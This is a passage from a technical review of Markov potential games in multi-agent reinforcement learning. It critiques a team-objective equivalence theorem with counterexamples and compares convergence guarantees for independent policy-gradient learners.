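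Equilibrium data have a more basic limit if the fitted potential will serve as a common reward. A payoff difference gives an equation that the potential must satisfy, while an equilibrium gives only inequalities. Suppose someone observes the Cournot firms at many levels of demand $s$, and each firm always produces $s/3$. The function $-(a_1-s/3)^2-(a_2-s/3)^2$ fits every observation perfectly. But it has no cross term, so it wrongly implies that a firm's best output doesn't depend on its rival's. Agents trained on it would reach the right equilibrium, but each would misjudge its incentives whenever its rival produced anything other than $s/3$.

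Known shifts in individual incentives would help. If an observer knows that firm $i$'s marginal profit has risen by $x_i$, then at an interior equilibrium the rest of the potential must have a slope of $-x_i$, so each observation again gives an equation. The synthetic data of Garg and Jaakkola include player-specific context of this general kind, but their models of the court and the Senate do not. *Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity* (2017) avoids the computational difficulty with a polynomial-time method based on regularised logistic regression. The method learns games in which payoffs are sums over pairs of players, but these payoffs need not be symmetric, so it can return a game with no potential function and therefore no common reward to give the agents.

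## Does the fitted team objective still work when actions change the state?

When actions change the state, the fitted team objective can fail even if the agents know the exact potential $\phi(s,a)$ of the stage game in every state. Mguni and colleagues claim that agents who know $\phi$ can treat the whole stochastic game as a team problem with reward $\phi$, and that the team's best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. But their proof fails at the step where the dummy terms should cancel, and some very small games satisfy the theorem's conditions but not its conclusion. The claim is true under stronger conditions, though these exclude many of the games for which one would want a fitted potential.

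### The equivalence theorem

The theorem rests on two structural assumptions, along with technical ones such as bounded and differentiable rewards. Every stage game has an exact potential, and state transitivity holds, so a change of state alone shifts $\phi$ and every player's reward by the same amount. Write the team's long-run value as

$$W^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

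According to the theorem, a joint policy that maximises $W$ from every state is a Markov perfect equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing only its own policy, whatever state the game starts in. Mguni had made the same claim in 2020 for games with finitely many states. He concluded that a computer can find these equilibria in polynomial time, because it can solve a Markov decision process in polynomial time.

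The proof has three parts:

1. The two assumptions together give $R_i(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+d_i(a_{-i})$. This is the same split as in a one-shot game, and state transitivity makes the dummy term the same function in every state.
2. An induction on the number of remaining rounds then shows that whenever player $i$ alone changes its policy, its value changes by exactly as much as $W$. A limiting argument extends this to infinitely many rounds, since distant rewards count for almost nothing.
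3. If a player could gain by deviating from a joint policy that maximises $W$, the deviation would raise $W$ too, which is impossible.

The decomposition is correct, and the last part would follow from the induction. The problem is the induction.

### Why the dummy term need not cancel

Summing the decomposition over time gives

$$V_i^\pi(s)=W^\pi(s)+D_i^\pi(s),\qquad D_i^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t d_i(a_{-i,t})\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

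For player $i$'s value to change by the same amount as $W$, the sum $D_i$ must stay the same when player $i$ changes its policy. It does in a one-shot game, because the others' actions are fixed. In a game with several rounds, the others choose their actions based on the state, which depends partly on player $i$'s earlier actions. Player $i$ can therefore change $D_i$ by moving the game into states where the others act differently.

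Take the last round, $T$. Let $\bar d_i(s)$ be the average of player $i$'s dummy term when the others follow their policies in state $s$. When player $i$ switches from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$, its expected dummy term in round $T$ changes by

$$\sum_{s_T}\big[P^{\pi'}(s_T\mid s_{T-1})-P^{\pi}(s_T\mid s_{T-1})\big]\,\bar d_i(s_T).$$

In their appendix, Mguni and colleagues set this to zero by evaluating the other players' policies at the previous state, $s_{T-1}$. That makes $\bar d_i$ a constant, so it comes out of the sum. The remaining probabilities add up to one under either policy, so the difference vanishes. But the others choose their round-$T$ actions in state $s_T$. If their policies are evaluated at $s_T$, the sum is guaranteed to be zero only if player $i$ can't influence the state, or if the others' behaviour gives player $i$ the same average dummy term in every state it could bring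 about.

The argument for earlier rounds has the same flaw. It rests on the inference that because $d_i$ doesn't depend on the state when the others' actions are fixed, its expected discounted sum doesn't depend on the state either. This doesn't follow, since the others' actions are not fixed.

### A closed loop that doesn't sum to zero

The induction fails even in a two-round prisoner's dilemma. Both rounds use the same payoffs as before in every state, so both assumptions hold, with the number of defectors as the potential. The second round is in state G if player 1 cooperates in the first round and in state H if player 1 defects. To keep the example small, suppose player 1 always defects in the second round and player 2 always defects except possibly in G. This leaves two choices, player 1's first action and player 2's action in G.

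| Player 1's first action | Player 2's action in G | Player 1's value | Player 2's value | Team value $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Defect | $1+\gamma$ | $1+\gamma$ | $2+2\gamma$ |
| Cooperate | Defect | $\gamma$ | $3+\gamma$ | $1+2\gamma$ |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | $3\gamma$ | $3$ | $1+\gamma$ |
| Defect | Cooperate | $1+\gamma$ | $1+\gamma$ | $2+2\gamma$ |

The rows, taken in order and then back to the top, form a closed loop of unilateral deviations. The moving player's value changes by $-1$, then $-\gamma$, then $1-2\gamma$, then 0, for a total of $-3\gamma$. So the players' long-run values have no potential function, even though every stage game has one.

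The whole discrepancy comes from the move between the last two rows, where player 1 stops cooperating in the first round. The team value rises by $1+\gamma$, but player 1's own value changes by $1-2\gamma$. These changes differ because player 2 now defects in the second round instead of cooperating, which lowers player 1's dummy term in that round from 2 to −1.

The cross-derivative test gives the same answer. Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 cooperates at first and $q$ the probability that player 2 cooperates in G. Then

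$$V_1=1-p+\gamma(1+2pq),\qquad V_2=1+2p+\gamma(1-pq),$$

and the cross-derivatives are $2\gamma$ and $-\gamma$, when a potential would require them to be equal. The slope of player 1's own value in $p$ is $-1+2\gamma q$, while the slope of the team value is $-1-\gamma q$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that follows its own reward moves towards cooperation whenever $q$ exceeds about 0.505. An agent that follows the team reward always moves towards defection. In a one-shot potential game these two gradients would be identical.

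This game doesn't yet refute the theorem, because defecting everywhere maximises $W$ from every state and is also an equilibrium. But the first and last rows of the table have the same team value, since play never reaches G when player 1 defects. An algorithm that optimises only from the starting state can therefore return either one. If it leaves player 2 cooperating in G, player 1 can gain $2\gamma-1$ by cooperating first.

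### A team optimum that isn't an equilibrium

To refute the theorem, we need a game in which a player has a reason to deviate from the team's best plan. Player 1 first chooses whether to go to state A or B. In the next round, player 2 plays $x$ or $y$, and the game ends. The potential is 1 if player 2 plays $x$ in A, 0.5 if it plays $y$ in B, and 0 otherwise, including in the starting state. Player 2's reward is the potential. Player 1's reward is the potential, plus a bonus of 10 if player 2 plays $y$.

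Both assumptions hold, because player 1's dummy term is 10 for $y$ and 0 for $x$ in every state, and player 2's is always zero. The team's best plan is for player 1 to go to A, where player 2 plays $x$, and for player 2 to play $y$ if the game reaches B. This plan has a team value of $\gamma$, which is also what player 1 gets in the second round. But player 1 would get $10.5\gamma$ by going to B instead, a gain of $9.5\gamma$, so the team optimum isn't an equilibrium. In the Markov perfect equilibrium, player 1 goes to B and the team value is half as large.

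The 10 does not affect the team problem. If it were 1,000, the potential and the team's plan would stay the same, but player 1's gain from deviating would grow to $999.5\gamma$. Difference regression removes dummy terms by design, so even a perfect fit does not reveal this incentive. The paper's robustness result doesn't help either, because it bounds only the loss in team value. Mguni and colleagues show that an error of at most $\epsilon$ in the potential reduces team value by at most $\epsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, but here the error is zero and player 1 still gains by deviating.

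At a maximum of $W$, a player can gain by changing its policy only through its dummy term, and only from the second round onwards, because it has no influence on the state in which the others first act. If the dummy term varies by at most $\Delta$, the gain is at most $\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $99\Delta$ when $\gamma=0.99$. With a single later round, the limit is $\gamma\Delta$. In this example that is $10\gamma$, and the actual gain is close to it.

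Mguni and colleagues state their theorem for continuous states and actions, and one might hope that smoothness rescues it. It doesn't. Let the state be a number $s$ between 0 and 1. In every round player 1 chooses the next state, and player 2 chooses a number $y$ between 0 and 1. Let

$$\phi=-(y-s)^2-s,\qquad R_2=\phi,\qquad R_1=\phi+10y.$$

At the team optimum, player 2 matches the state and player 1 keeps the state at zero. But when player 2 matches the state, player 1 earns $9s$ per round, so it does better by holding the state at 1. Starting from $s=0$ with $\gamma=0.99$, this deviation raises player 1's discounted return by 891.

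### The published counterexamples

*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) gives a counterexample with infinitely many rounds, again built from the prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs are each 3 lower than the ones used here, which doesn't change any comparison. The state records whether both players cooperated in the previous round, and the game starts as if they had. A player can always defect, always cooperate, or cooperate conditionally, meaning only when the state indicates that both just cooperated.

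The loop starts with player 1 always defecting and player 2 cooperating conditionally:

- Player 1 switches to conditional cooperation, and its value changes by $(2\gamma-1)/(1-\gamma)$.
- Player 2 switches to unconditional cooperation. Play stays the same, so its value does too.
- Player 1 goes back to always defecting and gains $1/(1-\gamma)$.
- Player 2 goes back to conditional cooperation and gains $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

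The total is $3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 297 when $\gamma=0.99$. The paper describes all four changes as gains, but player 2's first switch changes nothing, and player 1's first switch is a gain only when $\gamma$ is above one half. The conclusion still holds because the total is positive for every positive discount factor.

According to a footnote in the paper, this game meets the conditions of Mguni's 2020 preprint, so some of the preprint's propositions "would need more consideration", particularly the one that extends the potential to infinitely many rounds. The 2021 theorem needs the same proposition under the same two conditions, so the counterexample applies there too. When Mguni and colleagues discuss the other paper, they call its assumption of a long-run potential strong and hard to verify, but they do not mention the counterexample.

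The example also matters for what agents learn. If the players are patient, they can both cooperate conditionally in equilibrium, and each gets 2 per round instead of the 1 they get from mutual defection. The team objective ranks this equilibrium last because nobody ever defects, so the number of defectors is zero, the lowest possible value, in every round. This contradicts Mguni and colleagues' further claim that every Markov perfect equilibrium is a local optimum of the team value.

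*Gradient play in stochastic games* also reports simulations of this game in which each player follows the gradient of its own reward, with $\gamma=0.95$. The players started by cooperating at least 60% of the time after mutual cooperation, and defecting otherwise. They reached the cooperative equilibrium in about 77% of trials when the state recorded past cooperation incorrectly 1% of the time, and in about 48% when it did so 10% of the time. With small enough steps, exact gradient ascent on the number of defectors would instead lead to mutual defection from any of these starting points. Defecting raises the team reward immediately and makes the next state more likely to be one in which both players defect.

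Leonardos and colleagues construct two more games in which every stage game has a potential but the long-run values don't. In one of them, agent A gets 2 per round in state 0 and nothing in state 1, while agent B gets 2 per round in state 1 and nothing in state 0. Their actions don't affect immediate rewards, so each stage game trivially has a potential. But the state flips whenever their actions differ, so the agents are in effect playing matching pennies over the next state. The game has no deterministic equilibrium, whereas every Markov potential game has at least one. It also violates state transitivity, because moving from state 0 to state 1 lowers A's reward by 2 and raises B's by 2. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that potentials in the stage games are enough, but not to the theorem of Mguni and colleagues.

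The other game is a Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but disagree about which outcome is better. It continues only as long as both choose action 0, which they do with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Each player's value is then

$$V_i=\frac{\phi_0(\pi)+u_i(\pi_{-i})}{1-\gamma pq},$$

where $\phi_0$ is the stage potential and $u_i$ the dummy term. The numerator splits in the usual way, but the denominator contains both players' probabilities. A player who chooses action 0 more often makes the game last longer, and so collects its dummy term more times. (State transitivity fails here too, since ending the game costs the two players different amounts.)

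Potentials in the stage games aren't necessary either. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game with a constant-sum stage that has no potential on its own. In the next round, each agent receives what the other earned in that stage, scaled up to offset the discount. Both agents get the same total over the two rounds, so their long-run values can have a potential.

### Conditions that are enough

The simplest remedy is to consider only games in which all agents have identical rewards, or rewards that differ only by a constant for each agent. Each dummy term $D_i$ is then a constant, and $W$ is a long-run potential. This condition covers ordinary cooperative tasks but excludes every game in which an agent has a separate interest in what the others do. It also leaves little to fit, because any agent's reward already serves as the potential.

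A long-run potential also exists if every stage game has a potential and the transitions do not depend on the agents' actions. Both Leonardos and colleagues and *Gradient play in stochastic games* prove this. No policy can affect how often each state occurs, so the game is a weighted collection of one-shot games. A Cournot market in which demand rises and falls with the weather qualifies. It violates state transitivity, but neither firm can change the level of demand the other faces. Mguni and colleagues rightly object that this condition removes all planning. It excludes any task in which an action moves a robot, uses up fuel or sends traffic down a road.

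Leonardos and colleagues also have a more general condition, which concerns the discounted sum of the dummy terms directly. Allowing the dummy terms to vary with the state, it is

$$\nabla_{\pi_i(s)}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t d_i(s_t,a_{-i,t})\,\Big|\,s_0=s'\Big]=c_s\mathbf{1}$$

for all states $s$ and $s'$. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ has a one for each of player $i$'s actions. Since all entries of the gradient are equal, shifting probability from one action to another leaves the sum unchanged to first order. This is exactly the property that the faulty induction takes for granted. The paper introduces the condition in words as equality of the dummy terms across states, but that alone would be no stronger than what state transitivity provides, and the prisoner's dilemma examples show that it isn't enough. The equation does the work. It is also hard to check, as it has to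 hold for every joint policy and not only for the ones the agents end up using.

Mguni and colleagues call this condition a special case of their own, but the Cournot market with outside demand is a counterexample because it satisfies the equation and violates state transitivity. They also argue that their framework covers rewards of the form $g(s,a)+k(s)h_i(a)$, because dividing each state's rewards by $k(s)$ makes them state-transitive. Dividing everyone's rewards by the same positive number is harmless in a single-stage game, but dividing by different numbers in different states changes the problem. If one state gives a reward of 1 and another gives 2, an agent prefers the second, but after the rewards are divided by 1 and 2 respectively, it is indifferent between them.

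Another option is to limit what the agents can see. Suppose the state consists of one local state per agent, each agent's local state depends only on its own past local state and action, and each agent's policy looks only at its own local state. *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows that the game then has a long-run potential if

$$R_i(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\psi_i(s_{-i},a_{-i}).$$

Here the dummy term $\psi_i$ may depend on the other agents' local states as well as their actions. Agent $i$ can't affect either, so the term cancels.

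The paper's example is a shared wireless channel. Each user's local state is its battery level $s_i$, its action is its transmission power $a_i$, and its reward is

$$R_i=\log\Big(1+\frac{|h_i|^2a_i}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}|h_j|^2a_j}\Big)+\alpha s_i,$$

where $h_i$ measures the quality of the user's connection and $\alpha$ the value of battery charge. The potential is

$$\phi=\log\Big(1+\sum_i|h_i|^2a_i\Big)+\alpha\sum_i s_i.$$

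With two users, $|h_i|^2=1$ and both transmitting at power 1, the first part of each user's reward is $\log 1.5$ and the corresponding part of the potential is $\log 3$. The difference, $-\log 2$, is the user's dummy term, and it depends only on the other user's power. Each user has to plan over time, because transmitting now leaves less battery for later. But users must not react to one another's batteries. If user 2 lowered its power whenever user 1's battery was full, user 1 could reduce interference by saving charge, and its dummy term would depend on its own behaviour again.

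Mguni and colleagues criticise an earlier condition of this type for ruling out strategic responses to agents elsewhere in the system. That restriction is serious, but it also makes the cancellation valid. Their own induction works under a related restriction, in which every agent commits in advance to a schedule of actions that depends on the time but not the state. In the game with states A and B, player 2 would commit to $x$. Going to B would then earn player 1 nothing, and the team's plan would be an equilibrium among such schedules. It is no longer an equilibrium once player 2 can react to the state, as agents normally can in reinforcement learning.

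### Does the navigation game qualify?

Mguni and colleagues use a navigation task as an example of a game that satisfies state transitivity. Several agents try to reach a target $x^*$ without colliding. Leaving out an overall factor of one half, agent $i$'s reward in each round is

$$R_i=K_i-\alpha\|x_i-x^*\|^2-\beta\sum_{j\neq i}c(x_i,x_j)-\|a_i-\rho\|_M^2,$$

where $x_i$ is its position, $c$ is a collision cost that grows as two agents approach each other, and the last term is a cost of movement.

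The state is the list of positions, so we can test state transitivity by moving one agent and holding all actions fixed. With two agents, moving agent 1 from a distance of 1 from the target to a distance of 2 raises its distance cost by $3\alpha$ and leaves agent 2's unchanged. Any change in the collision cost is the same for both agents. Their rewards therefore change by different amounts, and state transitivity fails unless $\alpha$ is zero, in which case the rewards don't depend on distance to the target.

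The game does have a natural candidate for a potential, which counts every agent's distance and movement costs and each pair's collision cost once:

$$\phi=-\alpha\sum_i\|x_i-x^*\|^2-\beta\sum_{i<j}c(x_i,x_j)-\sum_i\|a_i-\rho\|_M^2.$$

The difference between $R_i$ and this function involves only the other agents' positions and actions, as the condition for local states requires. So the navigation game is a Markov potential game if each agent controls only its own movement and sees only its own position. SPot-AC's fitting loss would still penalise this correct potential, because the loss also compares the slopes of $R_i$ and $\phi$ with respect to the state, and these differ.

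In the version of the task that Mguni and colleagues use in their experiments, however, the agents observe one another's relative positions. For example, two agents might approach a narrow doorway. If agent 1 waits, it loses 1. If it goes ahead, agent 2 sees this and takes a detour, which loses agent 2 a reward of 3. The team objective includes agent 2's loss, so it is higher if agent 1 waits. Agent 1's own reward doesn't include that loss, so agent 1 does better by going ahead. Agents trained on the team objective may well navigate smoothly, but that isn't evidence that they have reached an equilibrium of the original game.

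### Large populations

The same obstacle arises in transport research. In *Markov Population Potential Game*, Liu, Zhang and Yao (2026) describe the known sufficient conditions, such as a common reward or independent transitions, as too restrictive for general transport systems. They model a large population of identical agents over a finite number of rounds, where both rewards and transitions depend on the population's distribution over states and actions. Ride-hailing is a typical case, since a driver's chance of finding a passenger depends on how many other drivers are searching nearby.

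Liu and colleagues give one condition on the rewards and another on the transitions. When both hold, the game has an explicit potential, and every point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum is an equilibrium. They report that transport applications often satisfy the reward condition but that the transition condition doesn't hold in general. The ride-hailing case shows why. A driver who moves to a busy district makes every other driver there slightly less likely to find a passenger. This changes an objective covering the whole population, but the driver has no reason to consider that effect.

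If only the reward condition holds, the same optimisation problem still yields a limited kind of approximate equilibrium, in which the long-run values of any two actions that agents use in a given state differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Liu and colleagues derive bounds on $\varepsilon$ that can be computed before or after solving the problem. This kind of equilibrium is weaker than the usual approximate equilibrium because it compares only the actions in use, so an unused action could be better than all of them.

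## How do independent learners climb the potential, and how fast?

Separate agents can climb a potential either by all training on the fitted potential as a common reward or by each training on its own reward, without fitting a potential. A common reward guarantees that a potential exists, because every team game is a potential game. When actions change the state, though, the potential's maximum may not be an equilibrium of the original game. Agents that follow their own rewards can converge only to an equilibrium of the original game, but they may not converge at all, and the known convergence guarantees mostly require a Markov potential game.

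### From SPotQ to SPot-AC

Mguni and colleagues start with a planning method, SPotQ, for the case where the stage potential $\phi$ is known. It learns a function $F(s,a)$, which estimates the discounted potential the team will collect if it takes joint action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, SPotQ computes a target

$$Y=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}F(s',a').$$

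It then refits $F$ to all the targets by least squares and repeats. If the fit is exact, each round multiplies the largest error in $F$ by at most $\gamma$, so with a discount factor of 0.99, halving the error can take about 69 rounds.

SPotQ has two practical problems: $\phi$ is usually unknown, and the maximum runs over all joint actions. SPot-AC is an actor-critic method, in which $F$ is the critic and the agents' policies are the actors. One round goes as follows:

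1. The agents act, store the results in a replay buffer, and use a random batch from it to improve the fitted potential $P_\rho$.
2. The algorithm computes the targets with $P_\rho$ in place of $\phi$ and updates $F$, which all the agents share.
3. Each agent adjusts its own policy parameters $\eta_i$ to increase $F$, by averaging $\nabla_{\eta_i}\pi_i(s)\,\nabla_{a_i}F(s,a)$ over the batch. The first factor is the effect of the parameters on the agent's action, and the second is the effect of that action on $F$ while the others' actions stay fixed.

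The buffer stores rewards rather than potentials, so every target uses the latest fitted potential. Old data also stay valid when the policies change, because the next state depends only on the recorded state and joint action. They would not stay valid for a critic that took only one agent's action as input, since the same action leads to different results once the other agents behave differently.

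Refitting can make the potential's additive constant drift from round to round, because the regression leaves it undetermined. A drift of 0.1 doesn't affect which policy is best, but it changes the correct $F$ by 10 when $\gamma=0.99$, and the critic has to adjust its estimates. Subtracting the fitted value at some fixed reference point would prevent this.

SPot-AC's published pseudocode uses SPotQ's target, which takes a maximum over joint actions, although Mguni and colleagues say that SPot-AC avoids optimising over the joint space. Methods of this kind usually replace the maximum with the actions that the current policies would choose in $s'$, and SPot-AC probably does the same. If so, $F$ estimates how well the current policies will do, and SPotQ's convergence argument no longer applies.

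### How independent are the agents?

The standard version of SPot-AC uses centralised training with decentralised execution. The agents pool their rewards and share a critic during training, and act separately only once they are trained. Cen and colleagues object that this approach can't adapt to changes in the environment without retraining, and that it raises privacy concerns.

MADDPG, one of the baselines in the SPot-AC paper, works in a similar way but trains each agent's critic on that agent's own reward. Mguni and colleagues object to such centralised critics because their complexity grows combinatorially with the number of agents. But SPot-AC's critic takes the same inputs, so it needs just as much data to cover the joint actions, though SPot-AC has only one critic to train.

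### How fitting errors add up

Mguni and colleagues show that if the fitted potential is within $\epsilon$ of the true one everywhere, the best team value changes by at most $\epsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is $101\epsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Nearly all of this is accumulated error, since an error of $\epsilon$ at every step has a discounted total of $100\epsilon$. Team values are also discounted sums over time, so the bound should be compared with their range. If the stage potential ranges from 0 to 1, the team value ranges from 0 to 100, and a fitting error of 0.01 changes the best value by at most about 1% of that range.

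The bound compares two optimal values, each computed with its own potential, so the loss from acting on the fitted potential can exceed it. Suppose there is one state and two joint actions, with true potentials $2\epsilon$ and 0, and the fit assigns $\epsilon$ to both. The team may then choose the worse action forever, which loses $200\epsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$. This is the largest possible loss if the team solves the fitted problem exactly. If the team value is also a long-run potential of the original game, no agent can gain more than $200\epsilon$ by deviating from an equilibrium of the fitted team game.

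The paper's second bound is on the slopes used for fitting. Summed over $N$ agents, the policy-weighted gap between the slopes of the fitted function and those of the rewards is at most $cN^2\epsilon^2$, so doubling the number of agents quadruples this bound. The proposition establishes only that the constant $c$ exists, so the bound can't be used to decide how accurate a fit needs to be.

### Why agents can climb without a fitted potential

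In a Markov potential game, agents that follow the gradients of their own values are jointly following the gradient of the long-run potential $\Phi$. In the algorithm of Leonardos and colleagues, each agent also projects its updated action probabilities back onto valid ones. The equivalence still holds because each agent's constraints apply only to its own probabilities, so projecting separately gives the same result as projecting the joint policy.

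Their convergence proof has three main steps:

- $\Phi$ is smooth, so a small enough step raises it by at least a constant times the squared length of the step.
- $\Phi$ is bounded, so the squared lengths have a finite sum. Among $T$ steps, at least one must have a length of order $1/\sqrt T$ or less.
- With the others' policies fixed, an agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which a policy with no uphill direction is optimal. A very short step therefore means that no agent has much to gain.

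Reaching an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium therefore takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations. The last step of the proof considers only one agent at a time, so it doesn't show that the agents reach a good equilibrium.

The hidden constants matter too. An agent's gradient in a state is proportional to how often the current policies visit that state, so the agent learns slowly in rarely visited states, even if it would visit them often under a better policy. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, removed this factor from the update. Each agent adds a multiple of its estimated action values to its probabilities in every state and then projects. They proved an iteration bound, up to a constant factor, of

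$$\frac{\min(\kappa,S)^4\,A\,N\,C_\Phi}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions per agent, and $C_\Phi$ the range of the potential. The coefficient $\kappa$ is the largest ratio, over all states and policies, between how often a policy visits a state and how likely the game is to start there.

The bound doesn't depend explicitly on the number of states, but $\kappa$ often does. If a game starts in one of 1,000 states with equal probability, and some policy spends nearly all its time in one of them, $\kappa$ is close to 1,000 and its fourth power is close to a trillion. Even with $\kappa=1$, the formula gives about $4\times10^{15}$ iterations for eight agents with five actions each, a discount factor of 0.99, and a potential with a range of 100, if the equilibrium must be accurate to 1% of that range. The bound is a worst-case limit and a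 poor estimate of training time. Its main theoretical attraction is that it grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

For team games, Ding and colleagues prove a much better bound, $\kappa' AN/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$, where $\kappa'$ is never larger than $\kappa$. With $\kappa'=1$, this bound gives about $4\times10^9$ iterations for the same example. It would apply to agents trained on a fitted potential if they stopped refitting the potential and used this update with exact action values. SPot-AC keeps refitting the potential and does not use this update with exact action values, and Mguni and colleagues give no comparable rate for it.

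These bounds apply to the average or best joint policy during training, and the final policy could be worse. For two-player team games, Ding and colleagues also prove that the policies eventually reach equilibrium and stay near it. They use an "optimistic" gradient method, which computes each new policy in two gradient steps, together with a slowly changing critic. The same algorithm converges in two-player zero-sum games, where ordinary policy gradient can diverge, so the agents don't need to know which kind of game they are playing. The guaranteed rate is slow, with the average gap shrinking only as $T^{-1/6}$.

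### Multiplicative updates in one-shot games

Cen and colleagues use a different update, natural policy gradient with entropy regularisation, and analyse it only for one-shot potential games. Each agent computes the expected payoff $r_i(a)$ of every action against the others' current policies, and sets

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a)\propto \pi_i(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\exp(\eta\,r_i(a)).$$

The exponential gives more weight to actions with higher payoffs. The exponent $1-\eta\tau$ pulls the policy slightly towards uniform, as if the agent received a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of its policy. Consider a coordination game that pays 1 if both agents choose A, 0.5 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. If each agent chooses A half the time, its expected payoff is 0.5 from A and 0.25 from B. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.25, one update raises each agent's probability of choosing A to about 51.6%.

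The entropy bonus shifts the equilibrium, but it adds no more than $\tau\log A$ to what an agent could gain by deviating, or about 0.016 for five actions and $\tau=0.01$. With a suitably small $\tau$, the method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ iterations. This is a worse power of $\epsilon$ than in the gradient results above, but the number of iterations depends only logarithmically on the number of actions. If the range of the potential stays fixed, the number of iterations grows at most with the square root of the number of agents. But the range can itself grow with the number of agents. For example, ten agents who never affect one another and have payoffs between 0 and 1 have a potential with a range of 10.

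### Learning from samples

In practice, agents have to estimate their gradients from play. Leonardos and colleagues do this by multiplying an episode's total reward by the sum of the scores of the agent's actions. When the policy parameters are the action probabilities, an action with probability $p$ has a score of $1/p$. An action with probability 0.001 is rarely tried but has a score of 1,000 when it is, which makes the estimates very noisy. So each agent mixes its policy with uniform random actions. With five actions and 10% exploration, no probability falls below 0.02 and no score exceeds 50. But exploration reduces reward, so a more accurate equilibrium requires less of it, which makes the estimates noisier again. The resulting bound is of order $1/\epsilon^6$.

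Ding and colleagues reduce this to $1/\epsilon^5$ samples and allow infinitely many states, but they assume each agent's action values are a linear function of known features. The agents keep their policies fixed for a number of episodes, estimate the values by linear regression, and then all update together. The agents exchange no rewards or policies, but they must agree on when to stop and update.

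Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, remove this coordination. Their agents don't know the transition probabilities or the reward functions, or even that other agents exist. After every step, an agent does the following:

- It updates its estimated value for the state and action that just occurred.
- It moves its policy in that state a little towards the action with the highest estimated value.
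- It chooses its next action from its policy, mixed with some random exploration.

The value estimates have to change faster than the policies. For example, the step sizes could be $n^{-0.6}$ for values and $n^{-0.9}$ for policies, where $n$ counts visits. After 10,000 visits these are about 0.004 and 0.00025. The other agents' policies then barely change while each agent estimates its values. With accurate values, each policy change raises $\Phi$ unless the agents are already at an equilibrium.

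Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the policies converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1, although they give no rate. But this conclusion can fail because their algorithm keeps the exploration rate constant. Suppose player 1 chooses a risky or a safe action, and player 2 helps or hinders. Both receive 1 for risky and help, 0 for safe and help, −5 for risky and hinder, and −1 for safe and hinder. Helping is always better, so the only equilibrium is risky and help. If the players explore half the time, player 2 still hinders in a quarter of the rounds after learning to always help. The risky action then earns player 1 −0.5 on average and the safe action −0.25, so player 1 learns to play safe. The learned policies are not an equilibrium, since player 1 would gain 1 by switching to the risky action against a player who always helps.

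In this game the problem disappears if the exploration rate is below 40%. More generally, a low constant rate should give an approximate equilibrium, and reducing the rate slowly to zero should remove the error.

Etesami gives finite-time bounds for this kind of learning that hold with high probability. If agents keep their policies fixed while collecting samples, the average gap shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. If they update after every step, each changing its policy only in the state it has just visited, the gap shrinks as $T^{-2/15}$. The bounds don't contain the coefficient $\kappa$, but they assume that the agents keep visiting every state.

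The bounds also include fixed error terms that more training can't remove. One measures how far the game is from having an exact potential, another measures the bias in the agents' estimates, and a third measures how much a single agent's action can change the probabilities of the next state. The third term is small for one driver among thousands, but it is largest when a single agent can choose the next state, and the bound then guarantees little.

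### Faster convergence with a single peak

Convergence is much faster when agents minimise costs and the potential is convex, so that it has no inferior local minima. In *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, Plank and Zhang (2026) study agents with linear dynamics and quadratic costs in continuous time. In one of their examples, agent $i$'s cost includes a term for controlling its own state and, for each other agent $j$, $\omega_{ij}$ times the squared distance between them. Each agent's policy depends only on its own state, so no agent can influence another's behaviour by moving.

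If the interactions are symmetric ($\omega_{ij}=\omega_{ji}$), the game has an exact potential. Then, when each agent independently follows its own gradient, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. If each iteration multiplies the error by 0.9, reducing it tenfold takes about 22 iterations, however small the error already is. The total computation needed to reach error $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of agents and to $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

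With asymmetric interactions, the agents converge just as steadily, but to an approximate equilibrium. The remaining error is proportional to the largest total asymmetry for any one agent. For example, if agent 1 gives agent 2 a weight of 1, agent 2 gives agent 1 a weight of 0.8, and all other weights match, both agents have a total asymmetry of 0.2.

The table compares how the guarantees scale. It leaves out the constants, which can differ by many orders of magnitude.

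| Result | Setting | Guarantee | Work for a tenfold smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Markov potential game, exact gradients | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 100 times |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Markov potential game, samples | $1/\epsilon^6$ | 1 million times |
| Ding and colleagues | Markov potential game, exact values | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 100 times |
| Ding and colleagues | Markov potential game, samples and linear values | $1/\epsilon^5$ | 100,000 times |
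| Cen and colleagues | One-shot potential game, exact payoffs | $1/\epsilon^4$ | 10,000 times |
| Etesami | Near-potential game, policies fixed during sampling | $T^{-1/4}$ plus fixed errors | 10,000 times, until the fixed errors dominate |
| Etesami | Near-potential game, update after every step | $T^{-2/15}$ plus fixed errors | About 32 million times, until the fixed errors dominate |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Markov potential game, own rewards only | Convergence in the limit | No rate |
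| Plank and Zhang | Linear-quadratic game, symmetric interactions | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | A fixed number of extra iterations |

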